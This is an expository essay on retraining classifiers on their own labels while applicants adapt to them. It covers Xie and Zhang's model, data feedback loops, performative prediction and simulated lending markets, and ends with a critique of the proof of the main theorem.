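# Retraining a classifier on its own labels when people adapt to it

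## The retraining cycle and the people it judges

A classifier is a program that takes in recorded facts about a case and returns one of two answers. Colleges, banks and employers use classifiers to decide, or help decide, whom to accept. Applicants usually have some idea of what counts, and they prepare for it. The institution retrains the classifier every so often because a model that fits one year's applicants may fit the next year's badly. This creates a loop in which each classifier changes how people prepare, and their preparation changes the data used to train the next one.

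Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study a version of this loop in which the institution uses the current classifier to label most of the training data for the next one, because it is slow to have people judge which past applicants were actually qualified. They find that the classifier accepts a larger share of people with each round of retraining, while the share of people who are actually qualified can fall.

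Their example is a college. Students who apply this year know something about last year's model, so they prepare for that model. By the time they apply, the college has retrained, and it uses this year's model to judge them. Next year the college labels those applications with this year's decisions, treating them as correct, and trains on them. A student whom the model admitted is labeled qualified, whether or not she was.

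### Features, labels and scores

Xie and Zhang call anyone subject to the decision an agent. Each agent has features, which are the numbers the classifier takes in (a test score, a grade average), and a true label, which is 1 for a qualified agent and 0 for an unqualified one. The college observes only the features. Agents with the same features can have different labels. Among agents with features x, a fixed proportion P(1|x) are qualified, and this proportion goes up as any feature goes up.

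The college uses its training data to fit a score, h(x), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an agent with features x is to be qualified. The classifier accepts an agent when the score reaches a fixed threshold, such as one half. The cut-off is the set of feature values where the score equals the threshold, which is a single value if there is one feature and a straight line if there are two. Even if the college always keeps its threshold at one half, the cut-off will still move, because retraining changes which feature values receive that score.

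To fit a score, the college needs labelled examples, which can come from two sources. A human label comes from an annotator, such as an admissions expert who reads a file and marks the applicant qualified or not. A model label comes from the classifier already in use. In Xie and Zhang's basic model, model labels are hard labels, which are 1 for everybody at or above the cut-off and 0 for everybody below. The college could instead draw each label at random, so that an agent with a score of 0.6 has a 60% chance of getting a 1. Xie and Zhang propose these sampled labels as a remedy.

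### How far people will move

An agent who wants to get in can change her features, at a price. The usual assumption, which most of this literature takes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, is that she chooses her best response, the change that leaves her with the most after she subtracts its cost from the value of acceptance. Xie and Zhang write it as

x_t = the z that maximises f_{t−1}(z) − c(x, z)

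Here x is what she starts with and z is what she might turn it into. The term f_{t−1}(z) is 1 if last round's classifier accepts z and 0 otherwise, so acceptance is worth 1, and c measures cost in the same units. The cost is quadratic, c(x, z) = (z − x)ᵀB(z − x), where the matrix B sets how much it costs to change each feature. With one feature, B is just a number and moving a distance d costs B·d², so going twice as far costs four times as much.

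An agent below the cut-off ends with a utility of 0 if she stays put and 1 − B·d² if she moves the distance d needed to pass. Moving therefore leaves her better off only when d is less than 1/√B, a distance called her reach. Xie and Zhang's main simulations use B = 5, which gives a reach of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Nobody moves past the cut-off, because the extra distance would lower her utility.

Take one feature on a scale from 0 to 1, with the cut-off at 0.5. An agent at 0.3 gives up 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 to reach the cut-off and gains 1, so she comes out 0.8 ahead. An agent at 0.1 gives up 0.8 and still finds the move worthwhile. An agent at 0.02 would have to give up 1.15 to gain 1, so she stays where she is. Everyone already above 0.5 also stays. This leaves an empty band just below the cut-off, and everyone who was in it is now exactly at 0.5.

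This pattern does not depend on the quadratic cost. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) shows the same pattern when cost is plain distance. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) shows it when each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change. The quadratic form does affect the width of the band when some features cost more to change than others. In one of Xie and Zhang's variations, the two entries of B are 3 and 6, so the reach is about 0.58 along the lower-cost feature and 0.41 along the other.

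All of this asks a good deal of applicants, who have to know last year's cut-off exactly and price their own efforts correctly.

### One round, in order

A round is one cycle of response, decision and retraining. At t = 0 the college has only N human labels, and it trains the first model, f_0, on them. There is no response at this stage because nobody has seen a model yet. From t = 1 onwards, each round goes as follows.

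1. A new group of N agents learns about f_{t−1} and best responds to it.
2. The college goes back to the N agents of the previous round and attaches to each of them the decision that f_{t−1} gave. These are N new model labels.
3. Annotators supply K new human labels.
4. The college adds both batches to all the data it already holds and trains f_t on the whole.
5. The college applies f_t to the agents from step 1.

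In short, the training set grows like this:

S_t = S_{t−1} + N model labels + K human labels

The college keeps every label it collects. In the main simulations, each round adds 2,000 model labels (N) and 100 human labels (K). After one round the college holds 2,100 human labels and 2,000 model labels, so about half are human. By round 14 it holds 3,400 human labels out of 31,400, or 11 per cent. If the process ran forever, the human share would settle just under 5 per cent.

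The feedback loop closes at t = 2, when the training set first includes model labels for agents who changed their features in order to pass. The model labels added at t = 1 belong to the agents of round 0, who had no model to prepare for.

Agents respond to f_{t−1}, but f_t decides on them. Most work in the area assumes instead that people respond at once to whatever model is in force, as Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, point out. They show that pace matters a great deal: an institution that updates much faster than people adapt ends up following them rather than leading. Xie and Zhang fix the pace at one response per model, always one round late. For admissions this seems about right, since nobody can prepare for a model that does not exist yet. It does leave applicants exposed. They have stopped precisely at last year's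 cut-off, so if this year's is a hair higher, all of that preparation fails at once, and if it is the same or lower, everyone who moved gets in. (In Xie and Zhang's model the cut-off does not rise.)

K is so much smaller than N because human labels are expensive. Xie and Zhang give the example of hiring, where even an experienced interviewer needs time to judge one candidate. A model label costs nothing extra, because the institution had to make the decision anyway. In university admissions, Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). Until that autumn, Fortune (2025) reported, two people read each of the four short essays that an applicant submits, which comes to about 460,000 readings. The university has now replaced one of the two readers with a model trained on past essays and the scoring rubric. But it uses the model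 only to confirm the human score, so a person still reads every essay, which is far more human labeling than one human label for every twenty model labels.

### What to measure

The acceptance rate, a, is the share of agents who receive a positive decision. The qualification rate, q, is the share whose true label is 1 after they respond. The decision gap, Δ, is the absolute difference |a − q|. Xie and Zhang call Δ "classifier bias", which is easy to mistake for bias against some group of people. Because each training set is a random sample, their theorems are about the averages of a and q over many possible samples.

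The paper links each measure to someone's interest. Applicants want the acceptance rate a to be high. Society wants q to be high because it gains from having more qualified people. The college wants Δ to be low, so that it accepts about as many people as deserve it. These are rough proxies, because a leaves out whatever applicants gave up to get in, and Δ compares only totals. A college that admitted 500 unqualified students and turned away 500 qualified ones could still have a Δ of 0.

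The one-feature example shows how a and q diverge. Agents are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each agent's chance of being qualified equals its feature, so an agent at 0.3 is qualified with probability 0.3. With the cut-off at 0.5 and nobody responding, a and q are both 0.5 and Δ is 0. If everyone then best responds with a reach of 0.45 and the cut-off stays at 0.5, nearly all the people it used to exclude move up to 0.5, and a jumps to about 0.95. The qualification rate q rises only to 0.60, because an agent at the cut-off is certain to get in but has only a 0.5 chance of being qualified. Δ is therefore 0.35 before the college has trained on any labels from people who responded.

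Human labels need a measure of their own. Annotator bias, μ, is the average amount by which annotators overstate or understate people's chance of being qualified:

μ = average over x of [D(1|x) − P(1|x)]

where D(1|x) is the chance that an annotator marks an agent with features x as qualified, and the average runs over the population before anyone responds. If half the population is qualified and annotators pass 60 per cent of it, μ is +0.1. Xie and Zhang, who call this "systematic bias", use shifts of that size in one of their simulations, upwards for one social group and downwards for another. An average can hide things, of course. Annotators who are harsh on some people and equally lenient with others have a μ of 0.

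### Two assumptions that carry much of the weight

Xie and Zhang assume that every change in an agent's features is a real improvement. When an agent moves from 0.3 to 0.5, her chance of being qualified also rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so someone who reached 0.5 by effort is as likely to be qualified as someone who started there.

Hardt and colleagues assumed the opposite, that people game the classifier by changing their features without changing their true label. Their example is the number of books in the parents' house, which correlates with success at school. Parents who learn that a college uses it can fill the attic with books that nobody reads, which leaves the child no better prepared. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, take the view that people both game and improve. A student can learn the material or the quirks of the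 test, and a job applicant can study the work or memorise answers found online. An evaluator who sees only the result may not be able to tell which they did.

Assuming that people improve is reasonable in some settings. Shrivastava and colleagues also make this assumption, giving coursework, professional training and financial discipline as examples. Still, it is among the more optimistic assumptions. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either manipulate or improve, and those close to the threshold choose easy but uncertain manipulation over harder but certain improvement. In Xie and Zhang's model, people close to the threshold have the strongest reason to adapt, and all of them improve.

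Under the assumption that nobody becomes less qualified by trying, q can never drop below its value at t = 0. Xie and Zhang's main result, that q can fall, therefore means that it can fall back from the level it reached in round 1, when people first responded.

Xie and Zhang's other major assumption is that the K human labels describe the population as it was before anyone responded to the classifier. In their example, an admissions committee wants an unbiased view of which students succeed, so it asks outside education researchers to assess past student records, including those of people who never applied to the college. In every round, the human-labeled data therefore describes the same unprepared population, while the model-labeled data adds people who prepared. In an appendix, they consider a college whose staff instead check a sample of this year's applications, and find that the acceptance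 rate in every round is at least as high as in the main case.

### Where the model comes from

The two halves of this loop have mostly been studied separately. Strategic classification, the field that builds on Hardt and colleagues, studies how people respond to a classifier. In Hardt and colleagues' version, one side publishes a classifier, the other responds, and the game ends. Levanon and Rosenfeld also train the model before people respond to it. A few papers do retrain the model, but Xie and Zhang observe that in these the institution receives new true labels each time, which colleges and banks tend to lack.

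Research on data feedback studies retraining on a model's own labels, but not how people respond to the model. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses almost the same update as Xie and Zhang, adding some human-labeled and some model-labeled examples to the training data every round. Its motivating case is automatic photo tagging, and it holds the features fixed on the grounds that a tagging model is unlikely to influence which photos people take. Xie and Zhang instead apply the update to people who know what the classifier rewards. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) relates the research on data feedback and on people's responses to the wider problem of retraining any model that influences its own future data.

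## Each half of the loop on its own

A model can train on its own labels without people adapting to it, as when it tags photos. People can also adapt to a model that trains on true labels, such as a lender's model that trains on who actually repaid. Researchers know a fair amount about both situations, and retraining can stabilize in both.

### Self-labeling when nobody reacts

Taori and Hashimoto use the college's update without the response. Each round adds m human labels (Xie and Zhang's K) and k model labels (their N), and all the cases come from one population that never changes.

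They track a bias metric, φ, which is any number that depends on a case and its label. For instance, φ could be 1 when a photo is labeled "female" and 0 otherwise. The true level is the average of φ under human labels, and bias amplification is the distance between that level and the average of φ under the model's labels.

Their illustration is a set of photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the pictures to show which is which. A model built to be right as often as possible will label every photo "nurse", which is right two times in three. A model that labels a random two thirds of the photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor" is right only five times in nine, but it keeps the original proportions.

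Labeling everyone a nurse spoils the data quickly. With the label counts from Xie and Zhang's main simulations, the share of "doctor" labels falls from 33% to 17% after one round and to 4% after ten. The model's answers don't get worse, since it called everyone a nurse from the start. But anyone who later tries to train a better model on this data will have very few "doctor" labels to work with.

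Something similar holds for a cut-off, since hard labels with a threshold of one half are majority labels. Suppose the college's first model has the right scores. It labels everyone above the cut-off qualified and everyone below it unqualified, which is correct for most applicants on each side. When the college mixes these labels with human ones and retrains, the new scores are more extreme on both sides, but they still cross one half in the same place, as long as the model is flexible enough to fit them. So self-labeling does not move an accurate cut-off if the applicants do not change.

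### A limit on the drift

Real models are not perfectly accurate, and a small error could grow as each model learns from the last one's labels. Taori and Hashimoto's condition for keeping this under control is consistent calibration. A training method is consistently calibrated, with error δ, if

|average φ in the training data − average φ under the trained model's labels| ≤ δ

where both averages also run over the random choice of training data and any randomness in training. The inequality has to hold for every possible way of labeling the same population, because the mix of labels changes with each round.

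If a method meets this condition, and its error does not grow as the data set grows, then bias amplification never exceeds

(m + k)/m · δ

To derive the factor, suppose the training data has settled at an excess bias of A. The model adds at most δ to this, so its labels have an excess of at most A + δ, while new human labels have none. A share k/(m + k) of the incoming labels comes from the model, so the data can stay at A only if A ≤ k/(m + k) · (A + δ), which simplifies to A ≤ (k/m) · δ. The model's own excess is at most δ more, which gives the bound.

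With 100 human and 2,000 model labels per round, the factor is 21, so a training method that overstates the share of positive labels by 1 percentage point could eventually overstate it by 21. Taori and Hashimoto also derive a tighter bound for each round, which with the college's numbers is about 1.5δ after one round and 2.9δ after ten. The bound grows more and more slowly because each new batch is a smaller part of the data set, and after a million rounds it would still be only about half of 21δ. For a college that retrains once a year, only the early rounds matter.

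A training method can get a small δ by using sampled labels. If the model estimates the probabilities well, it is then consistently calibrated for any φ. Always choosing the more likely label does not guarantee this.

However, some models that always choose the likelier label still behave like samplers. A neural network large enough to fit every training label exactly will also fit the arbitrary ones. Given new photos that could show either a nurse or a doctor, it labels some as nurses and some as doctors, in roughly the proportions of its training data. This is a conjecture with experimental support, and Taori and Hashimoto rely on it for images. It does little to help the college, because a classifier with a straight-line cut-off cannot memorise its training labels and so will act much more like the model that labels everyone a nurse.

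### Images, activities and text

Taori and Hashimoto ran the procedure on three tasks.

| Task and measure | Model's share of new labels | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: share labeled "dog" (true level 50%) | 50% | 90 | up 0.3 points |
| Images: share labeled "dog" (true level 50%) | 80% | 90 | up 0.8 points |
| Activities: share labeled "female" (true level 70%) | 50% | 16 | 90% to 95% |
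| Activities: share labeled "female" (true level 70%) | 80% | 16 | 90% to 97% |
| Text by sampling: quotation marks per output | 80% | 13 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Text by search: quotation marks per output | 80% | 13 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The image task uses small pictures in ten categories, with dogs making up half of the data. The experiment began with 50,000 human labels and added 5,000 labels per round. The drift toward dogs was tiny, partly because the model's calibration improved as the data set grew. The added data also raised the model's accuracy, by 1.6 points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and by 2.4 points when it supplied half. Drawing a random subset each round to keep the training set at its original size made the drift larger and brought it closer to the bound.

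In the activity task, the model predicts from a photo what is happening and who is doing it. The figures in the table are for activities in which 60% to 80% of the human labels are "female". The first model already labeled 90% of these photos female, against a true level of 70%, so δ was about 20 points. When 80% of new labels come from the model, the bound is 5 times δ, or 100 points, which rules out nothing. For activities with a male majority, the drift went the other way, and the share labeled female fell below 10% within 16 rounds. An average over all activities would have hidden much of this, because the two drifts partly cancel.

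In the text task, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences by either sampling or beam search. Sampling draws each next word at random from the more likely ones, while beam search looks for the single most likely continuation. Beam search tends to produce runs of quotation marks, and these more than doubled over 13 rounds, exceeding the bound. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to beam search having no calibration guarantee. Another possible reason is that they estimated δ from the first model alone, which can only understate it.

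They then tried to make beam search behave like a sampler by training the model five times as long, until it nearly memorised its training text. This improved stability, with the final count of quotation marks falling from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting text it had not seen, and a quarter of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data, up from 11%.

### When the human labels run out

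Taori and Hashimoto's model gets some human labels in every round. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, study a model that gets none after the first round. They use linear regression with more features, p, than training examples, n. They fit the first model to noisy true labels. In each later round, the current model labels n new cases, and they fit the next model to those labels alone.

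Fitting to n examples can determine the coefficients along only n of the p possible directions, and the fitting method sets the components along the others to zero. Each refit therefore discards a different part of the model. The noise from the original labels is spread equally across all directions, so each refit removes a good share of it. The signal lies along directions in which the cases differ a lot, and a refit keeps almost all of it.

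Let τ = p/n − 1, and let s be the variance of the features along the signal's direction; the variance in every other direction is 1. Each refit multiplies the error inherited from noise by 1/(1 + τ) and the signal by s/(s + τ). With twice as many features as examples (τ = 1) and s = 25, the noise error halves in each round while the signal keeps 96% of its size.

The early rounds improve the model because they remove more noise than signal. After about eighteen fits, though, half of the signal is gone too, and eventually the model predicts zero for everybody. The total error therefore falls and then rises, and Wu and colleagues give a way to estimate the best round to stop from the original data. When they trained a standard image network on its own labels, its error also fell and later rose with moderate noise in the original labels, and the improvement lasted longer with heavy noise.

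*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a worse outcome for a linear model that is also trained each round only on new labels from the previous round's model. The errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the parameters eventually diverge. The results differ because Wu and colleagues use the model's exact predictions as labels, so no new noise enters after the start.

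Neither case applies to the college, which has thousands of applicants and only a few features. When examples outnumber features in Wu and colleagues' setting, each refit reproduces the previous model exactly. If the applicants didn't change and the college labeled them with its model's exact scores, retraining would leave the model unchanged.

### True labels when people react

Predictions can change what they predict. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation app that finds the fastest route home from a concert. If enough drivers take its advice, the route fills up and is no longer the fastest. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave the general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* and asked when retraining leads to a model that fits the data its own predictions produce.

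Write θ for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the features and true outcomes that the population has once it has reacted to that model. The institution deploys θ_t, collects data from D(θ_t), and retrains:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

A stable point is a model that this step returns unchanged. It is the best model for the population it produces, so the institution has no reason to retrain.

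Their example of a biased coin also works for loans. Suppose one type of borrower repays with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The bank gives them scores of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. It charges the lower-scoring type more, which lowers that type's repayment rate by, say, a tenth of θ, and charges the other type less, which raises its rate by the same amount. The bank starts with θ = 0.2, which matches the repayment rates before borrowers react to the prices. It then retrains on the new outcomes and gets 0.22, then 0.222, and eventually settles at about 0.2222.

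A stable point isn't necessarily the bank's best choice. If the bank took its own influence into account, it would choose θ = 0.25. This exaggerates the difference between the two types, but it also makes their behavior more extreme and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively optimal. In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that an optimum is usually much harder to find, because the institution has to know how people would react to every model it might deploy. To find a stable point, it often only has to keep retraining.

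Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly people react. If two models differ by a distance d, the populations they produce differ by at most εd. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one population into the other.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. A change of a given size in the data or the parameters changes the slope by at most β times as much.
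- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature that the loss has. A loss with a high γ has a sharp minimum, which does not move far when the data changes.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point. Suppose two models are a distance d apart. Their populations differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its minima for the two populations, which are the retrained models, are at most (εβ/γ) · d apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 when the condition holds.

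Without the condition, retraining can cycle instead of converging. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is always 0 when the model predicts one half or more, and always 1 when it predicts less. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The navigation app would also alternate if every driver obeyed it. The loss must 
also be strongly convex to guarantee convergence. They construct a case without strong convexity in which retraining never converges, however weakly people react.

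In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that the rate εβ/γ cannot be improved in general. They also found that using old data helps retraining converge. Under a slightly different measure of sensitivity, retraining on the last round alone is guaranteed to converge only when the corresponding ratio is below 1, while averaging the last two rounds can work up to about 1.15. Xie and Zhang's college keeps all of its old data, so it may benefit from some of the same damping.

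### A credit simulation

To test the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues used the credit records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. A simulated bank predicts default with logistic regression on ten features. People can change three of them: the share of their available credit they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each person shifts these features by ε times the model's coefficients, in the direction that lowers their predicted risk. The shifts are pure gaming because they don't affect whether the person defaults.

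Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The theorem's condition, ε < γ/β, was stricter than necessary, since retraining also settled above 0.01, the only value they tried that satisfies it. They also ran a version in which the bank takes only one small step toward better parameters each round. It converged for small ε too, although none of the values met that version's condition.

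When the simulation converges, everyone has shifted by the same amount, so nobody has overtaken anybody else, though they all went to the trouble of changing. The bank's model fits its data, but nobody is more likely to repay. Stability describes only the bank's model, so it can hold whether people have improved or have only learned what to put on the form.

### Who fakes and who improves

To find out which of these things people will do, we need a model that lets them choose. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many banks and loan applicants who adjust to each other over time. A bank sets either a moderate or a strict threshold. Good applicants, who would repay anyway, can apply as they are or pay to raise their score further. Bad applicants, who would not repay, can fake a better score at a low cost or pay more to become able to repay.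 Within each group, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the group's average.

In the main runs, a loan is worth 50 to an applicant, improvement costs 5, and faking costs 1. A bank gains 10 from a borrower who repays and loses 50 on one who does not. Half of the applicants are good. These figures are illustrative, so the results are best read as showing the direction of the incentives.

In the baseline version, moderate banks cannot detect faking. Strict banks can, but they also reject good applicants who have not raised their scores and bad applicants who have really improved. Bad applicants therefore gain nothing from improving that they could not get more easily by faking, and faking takes over. Moderate banks lose money on the fakers, so strict banks replace them. Good applicants then have to go to the trouble of raising their scores to get loans they already deserved. Couto and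 colleagues found this result from every starting point they tried. The banks make only correct decisions in this state, so measuring their accuracy would not reveal a problem.

Another outcome, in which moderate banks persist, is possible if good applicants outnumber bad ones by more than five to one. This is because a strict bank forgoes 10 on each good applicant who applies as she is, while a moderate bank loses 50 on each faker. In this outcome, good applicants pay nothing extra and bad ones fake successfully. With 85% good applicants, 15% of the starting points led to it.

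The outcome depends heavily on whether faking works. When Couto and colleagues let moderate banks detect it, 96% of starting points led to moderate thresholds, no extra burden on good applicants and real improvement by bad ones. They concede that perfect detection is a strong assumption, so they also tried a version in which moderate banks are still easy to fool but strict banks offer algorithmic recourse, meaning they tell rejected applicants how to improve and accept those who do. From most starting points, all the bad applicants improved, though good applicants still faced an extra burden.

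Recourse also produces cycles if most banks start out moderate, most bad applicants start out improving, and there are fewer than five good applicants for every bad one. When nearly every bank is moderate, faking is worthwhile and becomes more common. The banks lose money, so more of them turn strict. Faking is then no longer worthwhile, and bad applicants go back to improving. The strict banks are now turning away good applicants for little benefit, so they become moderate again. With the figures above, the cycle runs around a point where 92% of banks are moderate and 20% of bad applicants fake. Nearly everyone is better off in this cycle than in the baseline.

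In this model, a bank can do worse if it retrains faster. When Couto and colleagues made the baseline banks adapt five times as fast, with 85% good applicants and a gain of 20 per repaid loan, the share of starting points that led to moderate banks and successful faking rose from 30% to 52%. A bank earns an average of 9.5 per applicant in that state, compared with 17 when banks are strict and good applicants have adjusted. Presumably the fast banks give up their strict thresholds before good applicants have learned to meet them. Zrnic and colleagues, who studied a single institution, found that faster updating can benefit both sides. Couto and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from having many institutions, but consider the question open.

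The number of banks also matters. In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (2026), Couto, Barsotti and Santos replaced the unlimited populations of their earlier model with 300 players who imitate each other and sometimes change strategy by chance. With 100 banks that could all detect faking, the good outcome prevailed almost all the time. With 10 banks, the system spent about 14% of its time in the bad state, where banks are strict, good applicants pay extra and bad ones fake. When there are few banks and one turns strict by chance, the others can easily follow, and the applicants soon adjust.

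Having fewer banks does not always make the bad state more common, because a small group also produces fewer chance changes. When banks could not detect faking and 80% of applicants were good, the bad state was most common with about 30 banks and less common with more or fewer. Lending markets often have few lenders and many borrowers, though, and Couto and colleagues show that good detection alone may not protect the borrowers in them.

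### What changes when the halves meet

The combined loop breaks an assumption in the analysis of each half. Taori and Hashimoto's analysis assumes fixed features. Consistent calibration covers every way of labeling one population, but it guarantees nothing about a population whose features change from round to round. Once applicants have moved up to a cut-off of 0.5, hard labels mark all of them as qualified when only half are, and hardly anyone is left just below the cut-off to be wrongly marked as unqualified.

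Performative prediction needs true labels. A bank that lends to people who cannot repay will lose money, which pushes it to correct its model, either by retraining on the defaults or by copying a stricter competitor. The college has few true labels and none for applicants who prepared, so nothing comparable corrects its model when it admits an unqualified student.

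## Why positive decisions become more common

When applicants just below a cut-off of 0.5 move up to it, the college records all of them as qualified. The new data therefore has many positive labels at the cut-off and very few negative labels just below it, where those applicants used to be. If the college fits a smooth curve to these labels, the positive labels at the cut-off pull the curve up, so people a little below 0.5 get higher scores than before and the cut-off moves down into the range the applicants left.

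More people can reach a lower cut-off. An applicant at 0.02 could not reach 0.5, but she can reach 0.45. When she moves there, the model accepts her, which adds another positive label to the training data. Human labels counteract this, because annotators still mark most people in the strip as unqualified, but the college adds twenty model labels for every human one.

### The theorem and the count behind it

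Xie and Zhang state the result as Theorem 3.3. Under the retraining process,

a_t > a_{t−1} for every t ≥ 1

Their Proposition 3.4 shows that for any population, annotators and costs, there is some λ > 0 such that a_t tends to 1 whenever K/N < λ. A college with few enough human labels would end up accepting everybody. They give no formula for λ and warn that it could be very small, although a_t came close to 1 in several of their simulations with K/N = 0.05.

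Their argument starts from the positive share of the training set, s_t, which is the proportion of its labels that are 1. On average it follows

s_t = [(tN + (t − 1)K) · s_{t−1} + N · a_{t−1} + K · s_0] / [(t + 1)N + tK]

The first term is the number of positive labels the college already holds. The second is the number of positive labels among the N new model labels, and the third is the number among the K new human labels, which are positive as often as the first human labels were. The denominator is the size of the enlarged training set.

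In an example with N = 2,000 and K = 100, half of the college's 4,100 labels (2,050) are positive at t = 1, and the model accepts 70% of that round's applicants. The college adds 1,400 positive labels from the model and 50 from annotators. At t = 2, 3,500 of its 6,200 labels are positive, a share of 0.565.

Xie and Zhang reason that a training set with more positive labels produces a classifier that accepts more people, which adds still more positive labels. In their example, the training set starts with four people, two of them qualified. Four new applicants respond to the classifier, and three of them are then qualified, but the classifier labels all four as qualified. Humans then label two more people, one of them as qualified, so 7 of the 10 labels are positive.

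A rising share of positive labels doesn't show that the cut-off is falling, because s_t counts labels regardless of where they lie. If the cut-off never moved and the model kept accepting 70% of applicants, the positive share would still climb to 0.60 at t = 3 and 0.66 at t = 10, and would settle at 0.69. Whether the cut-off falls depends on how the college turns its labels into scores.

### A toy loop

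The drift is easiest to see with most of the college's procedure removed. In this example, people are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a reach of 0.30, and the cut-off starts at 0.70. There are no human labels, the college keeps only the latest round of data, and people respond to the same classifier that judges them. The college retrains by setting the new cut-off midway between the highest value it rejected and the lowest value it accepted.

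In the first round, everyone between 0.40 and 0.70 moves up to 0.70. The model accepts them and everyone who was already above 0.70, which is 60% of the population in total. The highest rejected value is now 0.40 and the lowest accepted value is 0.70, so the new cut-off is 0.55.

| Round | Cut-off | People who move up to it | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.75 |
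| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 1.00 |

The cut-off falls by half the reach each round, because people empty a strip one reach wide and the college puts the new cut-off in the middle of it. With a reach of 0.10, accepting everyone would take thirteen rounds rather than four. After that, the college has no negative labels left, so it cannot draw a boundary. None of these numbers depends on how many people are truly qualified.

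A standard way of training a classifier leads to the midpoint rule, even though any cut-off between 0.40 and 0.70, including the old cut-off of 0.70, would fit the first round's data without error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the labels, when a straight boundary can separate the two classes perfectly. When the model is trained by gradient descent, which changes it in small steps that each lower its loss, the boundary approaches the one with the maximum margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest cases on either side. This happens from any starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as selecting one solution from the infinitely many that make no training errors.

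With one feature, the maximum-margin boundary is the midpoint. The theorem covers models without a constant term. Adding one can shift the boundary, but for a single feature between 0 and 1, the boundary still ends up at the midpoint. However, Soudry and colleagues found that the distance to the maximum-margin solution shrinks roughly as 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of steps, so a training run of ordinary length could stop well short of it.

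The toy loop also makes drift easy because it leaves the strip completely empty. The college in Xie and Zhang's model keeps its old data and adds human labels, and both put negative labels back into the strip.

### A model that fits its data perfectly

To prove the theorem, Xie and Zhang assume that the college can learn its training data perfectly (Assumption 3.1). That is, whatever the mix of labels, some available score h_t(x) equals the average training label among people with features x. They make this assumption to exclude learning errors, so that any drift must come from the interaction between people and the model.

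We keep this assumption and ignore random variation between samples. Let c be the first model's cut-off. The average human label is below the threshold for people below c, and at or above the threshold for everyone else. The first model accepts people at or above c, so its hard labels are 0 below c and 1 from c upward.

If the college mixes the two kinds of label, in any proportions, the second model makes the same decisions as the first. Below c, the college averages zeros with human labels whose mean is under the threshold, so the result is also under the threshold. From c upward, it averages ones with human labels whose mean is at or above the threshold, so the result can't fall below it. The same reasoning applies to every later model.

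The cut-off never moves. The number of people who gather at c or remain below it doesn't matter, because each average includes only people with the same features. The ratio of human to model labels doesn't matter either, because even with K = 0, the human labels from round 0 stay in the training set and keep the averages on the correct side.

If we take Assumption 3.1 literally, acceptance rises once, when people first respond, and stays constant after round 1, contrary to Theorem 3.3. In the example with evenly spread applicants, a cut-off of 0.5 and a reach of 0.45, it rises from 0.50 to 0.95 and stays there because the other 5% of applicants can never reach the cut-off. Acceptance therefore tends to 1 only if everyone could reach the first cut-off, contrary to Proposition 3.4.

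Hardt proved a general version of the point about crowding. A model's total loss adds up its loss at each feature value, weighted by how often that value occurs. If the model can choose its prediction separately at each value, changing these frequencies does not change the best prediction at any value. Hardt shows this for squared loss and for cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression uses. He also finds that, given unlimited data, a model retrained only on labels sampled from its own predictions does not change.

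The result requires every feature value to keep appearing in the data. The college meets this condition because its human labels cover the whole population. The toy loop does not, because nobody in its first round of data lies between 0.40 and 0.70. Even a perfectly flexible model would have no data to fit there, so the college would have to choose a rule for that range.

### Where the proof slips

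If the calculation is right, something in the proof must be wrong. Several steps are loose.

The first acceptance rate, a_0, is the share of people whose score reaches the threshold, but Xie and Zhang start by setting it equal to the average score. If every applicant had a score of 0.6 and the threshold were 0.5, a_0 would be 1, while the average score would be 0.6. In the evenly spread example, both are 0.5 when the threshold is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the college would accept only 30% of applicants, and the first batch of model labels would lower the positive share from 0.50 to 0.40.

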